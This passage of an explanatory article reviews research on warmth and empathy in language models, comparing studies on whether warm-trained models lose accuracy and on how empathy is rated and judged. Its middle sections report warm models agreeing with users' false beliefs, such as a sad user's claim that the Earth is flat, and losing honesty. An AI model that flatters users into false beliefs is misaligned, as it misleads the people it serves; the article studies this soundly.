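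It also doesn't show that the lay raters were wrong about helpfulness, which the experts didn't rate. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement made anyone feel or act worse, and endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly. The experts' agreement on endorsement was low and uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), perhaps partly because a sentence like "you have every right to be angry with her" can soothe and endorse at once.

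A single empathy score would not distinguish the friend from the therapist, since soothing would raise the score of both. Which is better depends on the use. The developers of a companion app might accept some endorsement that a counselling service would want to prevent.

### Whether warmer models make more mistakes

Endorsement is more clearly harmful when the user's belief is false. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories.

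The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The study's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for ordinary questions. If the finding applies to customer service, a warm chatbot might wrongly reassure a bereaved customer who believes the estate owes nothing.

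Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation because training a model on casual conversations may make it worse at exam-style questions whatever the tone. To test this, they trained three small models on ChatGPT's original replies as a control, and on warm versions of the same replies. In this experiment, the warm replies did not lower accuracy more than the originals did. Averaged over the three models and the trivia, misconception and medical tests that both teams used, accuracy fell from 66% to 59% after training on the original replies and to 60% after training on the warm ones.

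That is a serious challenge, but other results suggest that warmth still matters:

- **Cold training:** Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models on the same conversations in a blunt, unemotional style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. If the conversations themselves were the problem, the cold models should have got worse too.
- **Prompts:** Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm without training it at all, and its trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. New training data can't explain that. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the content was emotional avoided the loss.
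- **Honesty:** When Shi and colleagues used training data that resembled the tests, constant warmth lowered the honesty scores of all three models, by 9 to 23 points.

The effect of warmth also varied by model and task. The same warm prompt raised Llama's score on maths problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason, but halved its score on medical reasoning.

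Differences in the experiments may explain much of the conflict. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. They also used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which retraining may damage more easily. The smallest model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained was also their only one to lose general knowledge, and they used larger models for their cold training. Researchers could settle the matter by training one large model on the original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations.

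Shi and colleagues also tried varying the tone by task, training models to be direct about maths, firm about false beliefs, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. They trained another version of each model to be warm about everything, so their study comes close to making the comparison that Shayegani and colleagues left out. Across 11 tests and three models, the varied tone scored higher 16 times and constant warmth 14 times, with three ties. The varied tone was better for honesty in all three models, but it had no clear advantage overall. Most of these tests check whether an answer is correct, so they may miss much of the benefit of a suitable tone.

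### Warmth and empathy are different things

The dispute is partly about terminology. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. A reply can show all of these signs and still misunderstand the user. They called an earlier version of their paper *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), but dropped "empathetic" from the published title, which describes the experiment better.

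Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score, along with human ratings, to check that training had made the models warmer. The score compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues tested this score on pairs of replies for which they had human empathy ratings. The more empathetic reply scored higher only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so sounding like a friend is evidently a poor sign of empathy, at least in replies like these.

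The study of warm models is therefore weak evidence that *empathy* makes models inaccurate, because a model can understand what a user feels without agreeing with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. But the study's warning about accuracy still applies to the many developers who try to make models empathetic by adding friendly and validating language.

### Choosing the more empathetic of two replies

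While collecting those human ratings, Shi and colleagues noticed that people used the scale very differently but generally agreed on which reply to a question was more empathetic. One rater might give two replies a 5 and a 3, while another gives them a 3 and a 1.

Shi and colleagues used this to build a test for automatic judges. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and an unempathetic one with similar content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median ratings to decide which reply in each pair was more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human order 80% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 78% of the time.

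Comparing pairs of replies solves the problem of some raters being stricter than others. Crowdworkers' and experts' judgments might look much more alike if researchers asked only which of two replies was better. Pairwise comparison also suits a company that has to choose between two drafts, and people probably find it easier than deciding whether a reply deserves a 4 or a 5.

Agreement is easier when one reply was written to be empathetic and the other wasn't. Shi and colleagues found that the LLM judges were less reliable when the difference was subtle, and the LLM judge in the coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues had the same weakness. When two good chatbots are compared, most pairs of replies may differ only subtly.

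A comparison also doesn't measure how good either reply is. The better of two replies may still be poor, and a chatbot that wins 70% of its comparisons could be competing against a very bad one. Comparisons also don't show which differences raters care about. One rater may value warmth and another insight, and they will appear to agree until they have to choose between a warm reply and an insightful one.

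The biggest gap is that these tests don't account for cases where the more empathetic reply isn't the better one. When Shi and colleagues scored their models with six empathy judges, the version trained to be warm about everything came first in 17 of 18 comparisons, ahead of the version trained to be warm only where warmth suited the task. About a third of the test items were factual questions with a known answer, where extra warmth may have been unwelcome, but the judges scored only empathy. A company would learn more by showing raters the user's request and asking which reply serves it better, with an option to say that both are too warm or too cold.

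### Predicting what happens after the reply

Even if contexts call for different amounts of empathy, a general empathy score might predict well enough which customers will complain or which patients will follow advice. To show that a context-specific score is worth developing, researchers need to compare how well the two scores predict an outcome measured outside the rating exercise.

The tests described here don't provide that comparison. Randhawa and colleagues report good "predictive validity", meaning that a program could learn to predict their annotators' labels, with F1 scores of 0.92 for warmth and 0.87 for understanding. They didn't test whether patients were better off when doctors followed the labels.

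In Ariel and Laban's study, models that let comfort replace practical help less often tended to rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies (a rank correlation of −0.71 across 15 models). But stronger models do better on most tests, so the votes may reflect general ability. GPT-4o ranked near the top even though it failed in 17% of the scenarios with an obstacle.

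A phone company could run the missing test by scoring a few hundred of its past bereavement chats with both EPITOME and a checklist written for its bereavement desk, then checking which score better predicts whether customers have to contact the company again. It should also try a checklist written for a different use, such as a grief chat. If that checklist predicts repeat contacts as well as the bereavement desk's does, the advantage over EPITOME comes from the checklist's detail, and the company could use the same checklist everywhere.
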